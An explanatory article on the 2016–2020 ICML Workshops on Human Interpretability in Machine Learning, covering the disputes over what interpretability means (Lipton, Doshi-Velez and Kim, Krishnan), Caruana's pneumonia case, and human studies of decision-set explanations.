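# What interpretability means: the definitional disputes of the 2016–2019 ICML human-interpretability workshops and what became of them

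## What were the ICML human-interpretability workshops?

The Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI) was a one-day meeting attached to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main annual conferences. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand what a model does and why. Researchers have not agreed on a more exact definition. Between 2016 and 2020, most participants came to the workshop to present methods, but a few argued about what interpretability meant and how to tell whether a method had achieved it.

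### Models and black boxes

A model is a mathematical procedure that turns an input into an output. A hospital's model might take a patient's age, temperature and medical history and return a probability of death. A programmer chooses the general form of the procedure, and a training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of past cases as closely as possible. One of the simplest forms is the linear model, which multiplies each input feature by a parameter called its weight, then adds up the results and a constant. The weights show which way each feature pushes the prediction and how strongly.

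A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. Trees have a reputation for being easy to read, which Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) challenged in their ICML tutorial, *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They showed a small tree with questions about animals and conferences, gave an input such as an owl at ICML, and asked the audience to clap or stomp depending on the tree's answer. They then moved on to bigger trees. After the last, which had about twenty questions, they asked whether anybody could explain the system's overall logic or guess which feature mattered most. A person can follow any single path through such a tree and still have little idea what the whole tree does.

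A neural network consists of many small, linked calculations. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the total is −2.0 and the function is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), so the neuron passes 0.12 to the next layer. After training, the network's parameters, which include its weights, stay fixed, while its activations change with every input. Large networks have billions of parameters, and a single weight seldom has a meaning that a person could put into words.

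A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Training algorithms use the gradient of a model's error with respect to each parameter to reduce that error. Researchers who want an explanation often compute the gradient of the output with respect to each input feature instead, and read it as a feature attribution, a score for how much that feature mattered. Kim and Doshi-Velez gave their audience a puzzle that shows why such scores are hard to assign. A bookseller's profit is the number of books sold, times the price, times an exchange rate. In 2016 these are 4, 1 and 3, so the profit is 12. In 2017 they are 5, 2 and 4, so the profit is 40. Changing only the number of books would have added 3, changing only the price 12, and changing only the exchange rate 4, which are also the three gradients at the 2016 values. These add up to 19, but the profit rose by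 28. The remaining 9 arises because the factors multiply one another, so it belongs to no single factor, but an attribution method whose scores must add up to the whole change still has to assign it.

People call a model a black box when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens between them. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, an invited speaker at the first WHI, described a case that shows why this worried people outside the laboratory. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) recounts how he and his colleagues trained several models in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients as outpatients. The neural network was the most accurate. A less accurate model, made of readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying.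 The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real, because asthmatics notice breathing trouble early, reach care sooner, and get aggressive treatment when they arrive. Sending asthmatics home because of this prediction would have denied them the treatment that probably lowered their risk.

The team never used the network on patients. Years later Caruana and others fitted a generalized additive model to the same data. This kind of model adds up one curve per feature, so a reader can look at each curve separately. It matched the old network's accuracy and showed the same misleading pattern for chest pain and heart disease, which the rules had missed. Caruana believed that the network had learned all three patterns, but he inferred this from what other models found in the same data, not from the network itself. Whether the model was right also depended on its use, since, as Caruana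 pointed out, an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the asthma pattern left in.

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to reverse-engineer the internal computation of trained neural networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes researchers in the field as looking for the features (patterns a network represents internally), circuits (parts of a network said to carry out a particular task) and learned algorithms that give rise to a model's behaviour.

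### The series, 2016 to 2020

The first WHI took place in New York on 23 June 2016. Its organisers were Been Kim, then at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Dmitry Malioutov and Kush Varshney of IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center. In their announcement in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), they wrote optimistically that researchers were beginning to build interpretable models at scale, using the same advances in large-scale optimization and Bayesian inference that had made black-box learning possible. Besides Caruana, the invited speakers were the economist Susan Athey, the psychologist Jacob Feldman, and the computer scientists Percy Liang and Hanna Wallach.

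The *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* contain 24 papers. They include one by Zachary Lipton (pages 96 to 100), one by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues on explaining any model without looking at its parameters, and one by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman on European data-protection law and a "right to explanation".

On the same day, ICML ran a separate workshop, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Two of its organisers, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Liang was also an organiser, as was Adrian Weller of Cambridge, who joined the WHI organisers the next year. Despite this overlap, WHI's organisers based their case for interpretability on more ordinary decisions.

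The organisers' call for the second workshop, held in Sydney on 10 August 2017, began with the examples of doctors choosing treatments, judges passing sentence and executives entering markets. The organisers wrote that the black-box nature of the most accurate models "offers little comfort to decision makers". The call, which ICML's *Workshop Program* (2017) prints in full, lists ten topics, starting with "Quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability". Quantifying interpretability means giving it a number, so that one can rank two models. Axiomatizing it means writing down the conditions that any such number, or any explanation, must satisfy, and then working out what meets them.

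Few of the nine papers in the *Proceedings of the 2017 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017) took up that invitation. Amit Dhurandhar and three colleagues did so directly, in the paper that opened the day. They defined interpretability relative to a target model, which may or may not be a human being. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee approached it through feature attribution for tree ensembles, models that combine the outputs of many decision trees. They showed that the usual scores were inconsistent, because a change that makes the model rely more on a feature can lower that feature's score. They proposed a fast, exact way to compute SHAP values instead, named after the Shapley value of cooperative game theory. A Shapley value averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the changes could occur. For the bookseller, that gives about 5.3 to the number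 of books, 15.8 to the price and 6.8 to the exchange rate, and these do add up to 28. An argument of this kind can show that one way of sharing out the credit is better behaved than another, but not whether the scores help a doctor understand the model.

Most of the other papers presented new techniques. One system wrote short programs to explain the behaviour of a game-playing agent, and another looked for the combinations of attributes that a classifier relied on. Only one of the nine abstracts, by Wesley Tansey, Jesse Thomason and James Scott, reports a human study, which they ran to compare their regression method with two others. In an invited talk about work at Netflix, Tony Jebara argued that users expect the relationships in a model to be causal and that causal models can also be simpler. Caruana's asthma example would support his argument. Weller gave the last talk before the panel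 discussion and described settings in which transparency does harm.

For the third workshop, held in Stockholm on 14 July 2018, the organizers asked for papers of four to six pages and welcomed works in progress, position papers and descriptions of open problems. Kim, Varshney and Weller edited the *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018), which contain 17 papers. Many again offered methods, or applied them to fraud detection, electrocardiograms or teaching. But several authors had begun to examine the explanations themselves. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola studied how robust explanation methods are. Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a benchmark for methods that estimate the importance of features. Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach asked whether people's trust in a model depends on its stated accuracy, and Richard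 Tomsett and colleagues asked to whom a model is supposed to be interpretable.

In 2019 the organisers merged the fourth WHI with a workshop on interactive data analysis to form ICML's *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)* (2019), held on 14 June. Its ten organisers included Kim, Varshney and Weller. The interpretability portion consisted of an hour of contributed talks and a longer discussion with Solon Barocas and Peter Eckersley about a California bill on pretrial release and detention. The list of topics still included rule learning, the psychology of concept learning and the interpretation of black-box models, but no longer included quantifying and axiomatizing interpretability.

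The merger lasted one year. In 2020 ICML held the fifth WHI, on 17 July, separately from the second Human in the Loop Learning workshop. Shanghang Zhang, Xin Wang and Fisher Yu continued to organise the latter from 2019, without Kim, Varshney or Weller. ICML lists Dhurandhar, lead author of the 2017 formal definition, among the seven organisers of the fifth WHI, where Finale Doshi-Velez gave a keynote.

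### The texts and the disputes

Two texts from these years often come up in arguments about the definition of interpretability, but only one was a workshop paper. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that researchers were using "interpretability" to mean several different things. He posted the paper thirteen days before the New York meeting, presented it there and revised it in March 2017. Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, which proposed ways to evaluate interpretability, is in none of the three proceedings. It appeared on the preprint server arXiv in February 2017 and supplied most of the material for the ICML tutorial with the clapping and stomping. Readers might mistake it for a workshop paper because Kim co-edited all three volumes and spoke on the 2017 panel.

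Mechanistic interpretability later got its own, larger workshop series. Its first workshop at ICML, in Vienna on 27 July 2024, accepted 93 papers (ICML, 2024), while the three WHI proceedings together contain 50. The second, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people, according to the organisers of the third in ICML's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The field has grown, but its vocabulary is still unclear. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability research, the broadest of which covers the entire field.

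Several disagreements from the WHI years continue in newer work. Researchers disagreed over whether interpretability is one property or many, whether to measure it by testing people or by some formal stand-in, whose understanding counts, and whether openness always helps the people it is meant for. Caruana wanted models that a person can read; others preferred to keep the complex model and attach a separate explanation to it. Critics worried that such an explanation could convince its readers while misdescribing the model, and that there was usually no ground truth, or known correct answer, to check it against. Mechanistic interpretability promised to settle much of this by looking at the computation itself. It also led to new disagreements about whether researchers can get a ground truth by building networks whose mechanism they already know, whether they should describe a network in human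 concepts or search for the concepts it has formed, and whether the methods serve any purpose that their users can state and test.

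## What did Lipton say was confused about interpretability?

Many of the researchers whose work Lipton surveyed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* claimed to have built an interpretable model, but few explained what they meant by the word. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and claims about the interpretability of models had a "quasi-scientific character". To decide, he compared researchers' reasons for wanting interpretability and the methods they used to pursue it. Both varied so much that he judged the term ill-defined. He argued that researchers were using one word for several ideas and would make no progress until they separated them.

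Variety alone does not prove this, since people can agree on what health is while wanting it for different reasons and pursuing it in different ways. Lipton's case is stronger where the same model is interpretable in one sense of the word but not in another, and the most useful parts of his paper are examples of this. He kept to supervised learning, in which a model learns from inputs paired with correct outputs. This let him examine the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks (those with many layers) are not.

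### What people want from an interpretation

Scoring a supervised model usually requires only its predictions and the right answers, so someone who also asks for an interpretation must care about something the score leaves out. Lipton concluded that people want interpretations when the training objective, usually accuracy on past cases, doesn't match the real consequences of using the model. An employer, for instance, wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a mathematical function that could be added to the training objective.

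The pneumonia project that Caruana described at the first WHI shows how large the mismatch can be. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) compared models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network reached 0.86, while logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, reached 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. Asthmatics in the data had usually gone straight to intensive care, so a model gained accuracy by rating them as low-risk.

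Lipton grouped what people hope to get from interpretability into five aims: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions. He used the pneumonia case only for transferability, but it also helps explain the others.

Trust is the vaguest of the goals Lipton examined. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a good enough score should establish it and interpretability has no purpose. Trust may instead mean that people feel more at ease with a model they understand, whether or not understanding it does any good. It may also mean confidence that the model will perform well on the real objective as well as the one used in training. A crime-forecasting model may be accurate and still take no account of racial bias in its data or of how its forecasts lead to over-policing. Finally, trust may mean being comfortable handing over control, which depends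 on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If it fails only where people would fail too, handing over control does not make the results worse. A pneumonia model that sent asthmatics home would fail this test, because doctors were not making that mistake.

Researchers also hope that a model will help them find causes. Supervised learning finds only associations, and an unobserved factor may cause both of the associated variables. Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data had 46 features per patient, from age to chest X-ray findings, but none recorded the care the patient later received. Someone who read the asthma term as a cause would therefore have concluded that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. Lipton thought interpretation could at most suggest hypotheses for scientists to test.

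Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change. Using a model can itself change those conditions, as would have happened if a hospital had sent asthmatics home because of the pneumonia model. In Lipton's other example, the American company FICO trains its credit-scoring models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the features, by asking for higher credit limits while spending no more, which may leave them no better able to repay a loan. A model chosen for its interpretability can therefore still transfer badly.

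Informativeness matters when a person makes the decision and the model only helps. A diagnostic model might show a doctor similar past cases, which could be useful even if the doctor learned nothing about how the model works. Caruana and colleagues learned from their additive model that heart rate was recorded as zero for 91% of their patients, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal.

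The last aim is fairness. Courts already used predictions of reoffending to decide whom to release, and even accurate predictions may discriminate by race. The pneumonia model raised a similar worry about age. Its risk curve jumped at around 86, and Caruana and colleagues wondered whether doctors, consciously or not, treated patients over 85 differently. They also allowed that the jump might be an artefact. The curve gave them a reason to investigate but did not show which explanation was right.

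Lipton pressed the question of aims harder in a follow-up, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017). He complained that researchers proposed technical solutions without first asking what purpose interpretability served, or whether any supervised model could meet it. He also thought people blamed the opacity of neural networks for problems that all supervised learning shares. The asthma pattern fits this description, because the readable rules, the logistic regression and the later additive model all learned it. A readable model did let people notice the pattern and correct it. With logistic regression, the team needed only to change the asthma weight from negative to positive, or to zero. But reading the model could not show them the right weight, because the data came from hospitals that had treated asthmatics aggressively.

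### Three levels of transparency

Lipton divided the proposed ways of making models interpretable into two groups, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model works, and he described it at the level of the whole model, its parts and its training algorithm. Post-hoc explanation concerns what else people can learn from a trained model, whether or not they learn how it works.

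A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. By this standard a linear model can do worse than a neural network. A network with five inputs, three neurons in the middle and one at the output has 18 weights and 4 constants, and someone with a calculator could work through it in a few minutes. Caruana and colleagues built a model of hospital readmission that adds up 4,456 terms. They call it intelligible, but instead of trying to examine all of it, their paper shows the six largest terms for each of three patients.

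Lipton admitted that what counts as a "reasonable" time is subjective, but thought that human limits keep the disagreement within several orders of magnitude. He also noted that a large model can be quick to work through. A decision tree that asks 20 questions on every path has about a million possible endings, yet a person needs only 20 answers to reach one of them. Kim and Doshi-Velez's audience was in the same position with the last of their trees.

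The tree also shows a weakness in Lipton's definition. He began with the idea that a person can "contemplate the entire model at once" and then replaced it with stepping through the calculations. These are different abilities, because a person could compute the small network's output many times without learning what the network was for.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive explanation. A node in a decision tree might stand for "diastolic blood pressure over 150", and a weight in a linear model might represent the strength of the link between a feature and the outcome. This rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, even if they have only a few. Lipton warned that even a weight with an obvious meaning can change with the choice of other features. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive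 or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

An invented example shows how this happens. A clinic has 1,000 old patients, 800 of them vaccinated, and 1,000 young patients, 200 of them vaccinated. Among the old, 10% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the young, 2% and 4% do. Vaccination halves the risk in both groups, but 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated patients fall ill against 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. An ordinary linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +0.012. Adding a feature for old age changes that weight to −0.06. Both weights correctly describe an association in the data, but a doctor who saw only one would not know about the other.

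Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, even on new data, which is some reassurance to anyone who runs a system that retrains automatically. There is no such guarantee for deep learning. Even for linear models, the proof holds when the model has thousands of meaningless features, so it doesn't help a person understand the trained model.

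### Four forms of post-hoc explanation

People often justify their decisions in words, and a programmer can train a second model to explain the first model's decisions in the same way. In one of Lipton's examples, one model learned to play a game and another learned to describe its strategy. The second model was trained to produce the explanations that human players had given, so its accounts might be plausible without accurately describing the first model's decisions.

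Visualization is another common form. Researchers may draw a network's internal representations as a map on which similar inputs lie close together, or alter an image until it strongly activates chosen neurons. When some researchers used the second method on an image classifier, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training images included so many animals.

Local explanations deal with one input at a time. A saliency map shows which pixels would most affect the output if they changed. Lipton cautioned that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map, whereas the weights of a linear model hold for every input. LIME, the method by Ribeiro and colleagues, instead fits a small linear model that approximates the original model near that input.

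Finally, a system can explain by example. It finds the past cases that produced internal activations closest to the new case's, so a doctor learns that the model classifies a tumour as malignant because it resembles certain other tumours.

Lipton grew more critical of these methods in a revised text, published in *ACM Queue* for May–June 2018 and again that October in *Communications of the ACM*. He added that researchers had discussed what form an explanation should take but had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanations they preferred. He was particularly doubtful about LIME. It is attractive because it works on models that have no gradients, yet people mostly apply it to models that do, and he was unsure what they then get beyond a noisy estimate of the gradient. For images, the result may also depend on how the user divides the picture into patches.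 Lipton asked how anyone could say which settings were correct without a rigorous objective. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) makes much the same complaint about LIME's neighbourhood setting, which determines how close a point must be to count as near. It objects that nobody has made explicit which aspect of an explanation the setting is supposed to control.

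The revised text also has a new opening, about the people who used to decide on loans, jobs and bail. An applicant who learns why a bank refused a loan can strengthen the next application or contest a mistaken premise. Lipton had raised this point near the end of the earlier version, where he complained that the literature on interpretability hardly mentioned contestability. He cut that passage, along with a closing section on the paper's contributions.

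The new opening gives more prominence to an awkward comparison with human beings, who have none of the three kinds of transparency. Nobody can step through a loan officer's neurons, give each one a meaning or prove that the officer's education would converge to a unique result. Yet people accept loan officers' post-hoc explanations, which may come from a different process than the one that made the decision. If networks are uninterpretable because nobody can follow their workings, so are the human experts they might replace. Anyone who counts those experts as interpretable is already using the post-hoc sense, by which some networks may also qualify. Lipton called this a contradiction between two popular notions of interpretability. The two notions contradict each other only if the word must have a single meaning, and the comparison makes that view hard to defend.

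### Lipton's four conclusions

Lipton first concluded that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. They do better on algorithmic transparency, but networks usually work on raw or lightly processed inputs, such as words or pixels, which people can at least recognise. To match a network, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features. Lipton and colleagues had found that, on clinical data, linear models could approach the performance of recurrent neural networks (which read a sequence step by step) only by giving up decomposability.

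Lipton's most far-reaching conclusion was that anyone making a claim about interpretability must define the term. Researchers who claim some form of transparency can show it directly. Those who offer post-hoc explanations should state an objective and produce evidence that the explanations achieve it. For example, a bank that says its explanations help rejected applicants qualify next time could check whether applicants who followed the advice did better than those who received none. Showing that customers liked the explanations would be evidence for a different objective.

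He also warned that transparency can conflict with the broader aims of artificial intelligence. Some arguments against black boxes would rule out any system able to match people at complex tasks, and a transparent model that wins doctors' trust now may delay better care later. He wrote that people who give up predictive power should make sure they are not simply giving in to institutional bias against new methods. The pneumonia team gave up a good deal of predictive power on one dataset, but it did so because it feared a specific harm.

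Lipton's remaining conclusion was that post-hoc explanations can mislead, particularly when designers optimize them to please people. He compared them to the reasons employers and universities give for choosing applicants, where words such as "leadership" and "originality" have often concealed racial or gender discrimination. Other researchers later tested how far an explanation can diverge from the model and still convince people.

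Lipton's paper lists five aims and seven kinds of interpretability but never systematically works out which kinds serve which aims. Readers learn that "interpretable" is too vague a claim, but get little help in choosing a more exact one.

Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, agreed that "interpretability" covers several concerns, and urged other philosophers to describe more precisely the ends it serves and how those ends are related. They added that people care about different aspects of interpretability, but whether an explanation deals adequately with a given aspect is a matter of fact. If that is right, stating a definition, as Lipton demanded, can make claims about interpretability objectively checkable even though people's needs differ.

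Researchers still have not agreed on a definition. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that the field has failed to formalise one, and cites a claim that no universal mathematical definition will ever exist. It proposes a general definition anyway, but concedes that checking directly whether a model satisfies it is intractable, and adds assumptions to make the check manageable. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) counts model access, code release and training documentation as parts of interpretability, none of which is on Lipton's list. In a survey reported in *Position*, 34 responses named six classes of explanation and 40 distinct methods. This supports Lipton's diagnosis, though it also suggests that the field can grow for a decade without following his advice.

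### Does anyone need the concept?

Maya Krishnan went further than Lipton in *Against Interpretability* (2020), questioning both the concept's coherence and its importance. According to Pedeferri's summary, also called *Against Interpretability* (2021), she argues that defining an interpretable system as one people can understand is not much help, because it doesn't specify what they should understand, which could be the prediction, the system's inner workings, or the justification for the prediction.

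Krishnan thought that people often confuse the last two. Describing how an input activated one pathway in a network gives a cause of the result, which may not be a reason to accept it. It is like answering a person who asks why you believe something by describing your neurons firing. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects transparency to satisfy a rejected loan applicant. Beisbart and Räz accept that such people mainly want a justification. They reply that giving the reasons for a decision still requires some explanation of how it came about, though perhaps not a full one.

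Her most radical argument is that people should pursue the goals behind interpretability directly, using whatever works. They want interpretability in order to get something else, such as fairness, reliability or privacy, and they can describe those goals without mentioning interpretability. Lipton laid the groundwork for this argument by tracing the demand for interpretability to objectives that accuracy leaves out.

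Beisbart and Räz called her conclusion "too quick". They suggested that interpretability might be valuable in itself because understanding is one of the aims of science. But they had already weakened this reply by observing that scientists usually seek to understand only the phenomena they find worth studying, and a bank's credit model may not be one of them. They also suggested that interpretability could be useful for many purposes, as money is. If Lipton is right, though, no single kind of interpretability is useful in that way. A proof that training converges will not help a loan applicant, and a list of similar tumours will not show that a model is free of racial bias.

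The pneumonia project suggests a better reply. The team's goal, to avoid harming patients, was easy to state without mentioning interpretability, but checking whether the network met it was harder because somebody first had to think of asthma. Once the rules had revealed the problem, the researchers knew several ways to repair the network, such as removing the asthma feature or retraining it without asthmatics. They rejected the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that they could not see, such as rating pregnant women as low-risk because they too had received aggressive treatment. Interpretability was a means here, as Krishnan says, but the researchers used it to find out which more specific goals they should have set, and they could not have pursued those goals directly beforehand.

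Krishnan's supporters might answer that medicine already has a way to find unexpected harms. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes a related position that puts accuracy before explainability. Its defenders argue that doctors should judge machine-learning models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, and accept some opacity if the results are good. This is a fair demand, and the network's AUC alone would not have met it, since that figure came from past patients and not from a trial. The pneumonia team considered a clinical trial of the network but decided it would be too risky. A trial might well have exposed the asthma pattern, but only by sending home patients who needed intensive care.

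Pedeferri reports that Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. Her argument works best against people who offer interpretability as a goal in its own right and cannot say what it is for. Lipton had already demanded that they explain its purpose.

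## How did Doshi-Velez and Kim propose to measure interpretability?

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, wanted researchers to test for interpretability, whereas Lipton wanted them to say what they meant by it. They defined interpretability, almost straight from a dictionary, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This leaves "explain" and "understandable" to be defined, and they admitted that nobody had a formal definition of explanation. They hoped that experiments would supply more exact working definitions, since an experimenter has to decide what counts as understanding before measuring it.

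Doshi-Velez and Kim found that researchers were supporting claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or sparse linear models (which give most features a weight of zero), and then wrote an algorithm to find the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that both approaches relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". On a slide for their ICML tutorial, Kim conceded that she had made such claims in her own work.

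Doshi-Velez and Kim accepted people's impressions as a first test of interpretability, because humans are the right judges of what is understandable. But impressions are a poor basis for comparison. One model might use only five features, and another might classify cases by their resemblance to five typical examples. Both are sparse, so sparsity doesn't show which is easier to understand. Impressions also can't show whether every model in a class considered interpretable really is, or whether a doctor and a loan officer need the same kind of explanation.

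### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, meaning that it leaves out something that matters. No algorithm can then optimise the missing part, and no score can measure whether a model achieves it. Lipton's mismatch between the training objective and the real consequences is one example, and they gave several others. A scientist wants knowledge but has no formula for it. An engineer cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A lender may protect the groups it has thought of but miss a bias it did not anticipate. Two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict, and people may not know how much of one they must give up for the other.

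Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be measured. Sensors may give only a rough location for a missile, but an engineer can calculate how rough it is and allow for it. Small datasets and poor sensors cause measurable errors like this, whereas incompleteness causes a bias of unknown size. Kim and Doshi-Velez told their tutorial audience that more data or a cleverer algorithm would not help with incompleteness. The pneumonia project supports their claim. Data on a hundred times as many patients would have given the team a more precise estimate of the asthmatics' low death rate, but acting on that estimate would have been just as dangerous, because the data would still have left out the asthmatics' treatment.

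Doshi-Velez and Kim think people can do without an explanation if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if experts have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the system in real use. Their examples are ad placement, sorting mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. Collision avoidance has high stakes, so high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. The tutorial added that designers may want to withhold explanations from people who would use them to game the system, as borrowers do when they raise their credit limits to improve their FICO scores.

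The need for interpretability can also disappear. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted that privacy and fairness researchers had formally defined some of their goals and then made rapid progress without it. Krishnan later made a similar argument, that people should pursue such goals directly. Unlike her, Doshi-Velez and Kim keep explanation for goals that nobody can yet state fully, where it can at least make the gaps visible.

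### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classified evaluations by whether people take part and how realistic their task is.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, researchers should have doctors make diagnoses with its explanations and see whether they make fewer errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested comparing this with how much explanations written by other people help with the same task, which is a demanding baseline. These experiments give strong evidence because they test whether the system serves its purpose. But they take up experts' time, and the results from one application are hard to compare with those from another.

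Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that ordinary people can take part. An experimenter might show them pairs of explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, participants receive an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. If a model rejects every loan applicant whose debts exceed 40% of income, someone who understands the explanation should predict that it will reject an applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $15,000. In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and must say what would have to change in the input to get a different one. The loan applicant would have to reduce the debt to $12,000 or raise the income to $37,500. Both simulation tasks have right answers, so they measure more than which explanation people like.

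Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher picks a proxy, a measurable property that stands in for interpretability, and shows that a new method scores well on it, for instance by producing models with fewer features than other methods do. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments on people had validated the proxy, though it could also be used when a method was immature or experiments would be unethical. In the tutorial, they asked whether a model with five features would save more patients than one with ten.

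Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that the evidence should match the claim. Researchers who say their system helps doctors need to test it with doctors or on a closely related task, while those who offer only a better algorithm for finding short rule lists can report how short the lists are.

Application-grounded evaluation is hard to reconcile with the argument from incompleteness. Measuring whether explanations have made lending fairer requires an exact definition of fair lending, but with that definition lenders may be able to pursue fairness directly and do without the explanations. Experimenters can get around this by planting a fault, hiding it from the participants and counting how many of them find it. The results apply to faults that nobody has thought of only if people would find those in a similar way.

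### The matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim also wanted to know which results would carry over from one application to another. They imagined a matrix with a row for each real-world task and a column for each explanation method. Each entry would record how well people did that task with that method. One entry might show how much a decision tree with fewer than four levels helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30.

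They then proposed to factorise the matrix, as recommendation systems do with people's ratings of films. Factorising means finding a few numbers for each row and column so that multiplying a row's numbers by a column's and adding the results gives approximately the entry where they meet. In an invented example, a bedside decision has the numbers (2, 0) and a search for bias in a lending model has (0, 2). A short rule list has (3, 1) and a full set of curves like Caruana's has (1, 4). The rule list scores 2 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 6 at the bedside and 2 in the search for bias, while the curves score 2 and 8. If the numbers for fifty methods were already known, a researcher could try two of them on a new task, work out the task's numbers from the results, and predict how the other forty-eight would do.

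Researchers would have to interpret the numbers themselves and test their guesses with further experiments, because many different sets of numbers reproduce the same matrix equally well. In the example, they might guess that the first number measures the value of a quick answer and the second the value of an overall picture. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested some likely factors behind the numbers. Tasks might differ in whether people need to understand one decision or the whole model, how much time they have, how expert they are, and which part of the problem is incomplete. Methods might differ in the number and form of their "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation, and in how these units combine. To a clinician, "neurological disorder" may be a single chunk that covers a long list of diseases.

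Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledged that the matrix would be expensive to fill, because every entry requires an experiment in a real application. They called for shared collections of tasks with experts available to do them, like the shared datasets researchers use to compare algorithms. The entries would also need a common scale, since a doctor's errors and a scientist's discoveries are measured in different units.

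### Does a simpler explanation help people?

Doshi-Velez and Kim soon joined experiments on the proxies. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied decision sets, collections of if-then rules. They told participants that a machine-learning system had worked out what various aliens liked to eat, or which medicines suited them. For each question, participants saw some facts about an alien, the rules, and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge.

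They varied the number of rules (2, 6 or 10), the length of each rule's conclusion, the number of times a condition reappeared, and the number of new concepts. For example, one rule might define "windy" as coughing or checking the news, and a later rule would use the word. The researchers could also leave the concept unnamed and write out "coughing or checking the news" each time. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 452 who passed a practice test.

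Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, extended the study to simulation and counterfactual questions, with slightly different settings. They recruited 900 people, of whom 367 met their criteria. Both studies estimated how many seconds each change added to the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues, recipes / medicines | Lage and colleagues, recipes / medicines |
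|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 3.8 / 3.3 | 1.0 / 1.2 |
| One more term in the conclusions | 1.3 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 / 4.6 | 5.9 / 6.0 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.9 / 1.9 |

Only the two effects involving concepts were statistically significant for both recipes and medicines in both studies. People were slower when the rules named a concept than when they wrote it out, which Lage and colleagues had not expected. They found no statistically significant effect of repetition on speed, although designers of decision sets had worked to reduce repetition. A count of rules therefore captures part of what makes an explanation slow to use, but shortening the rules by inventing new concepts could make the explanation slower.

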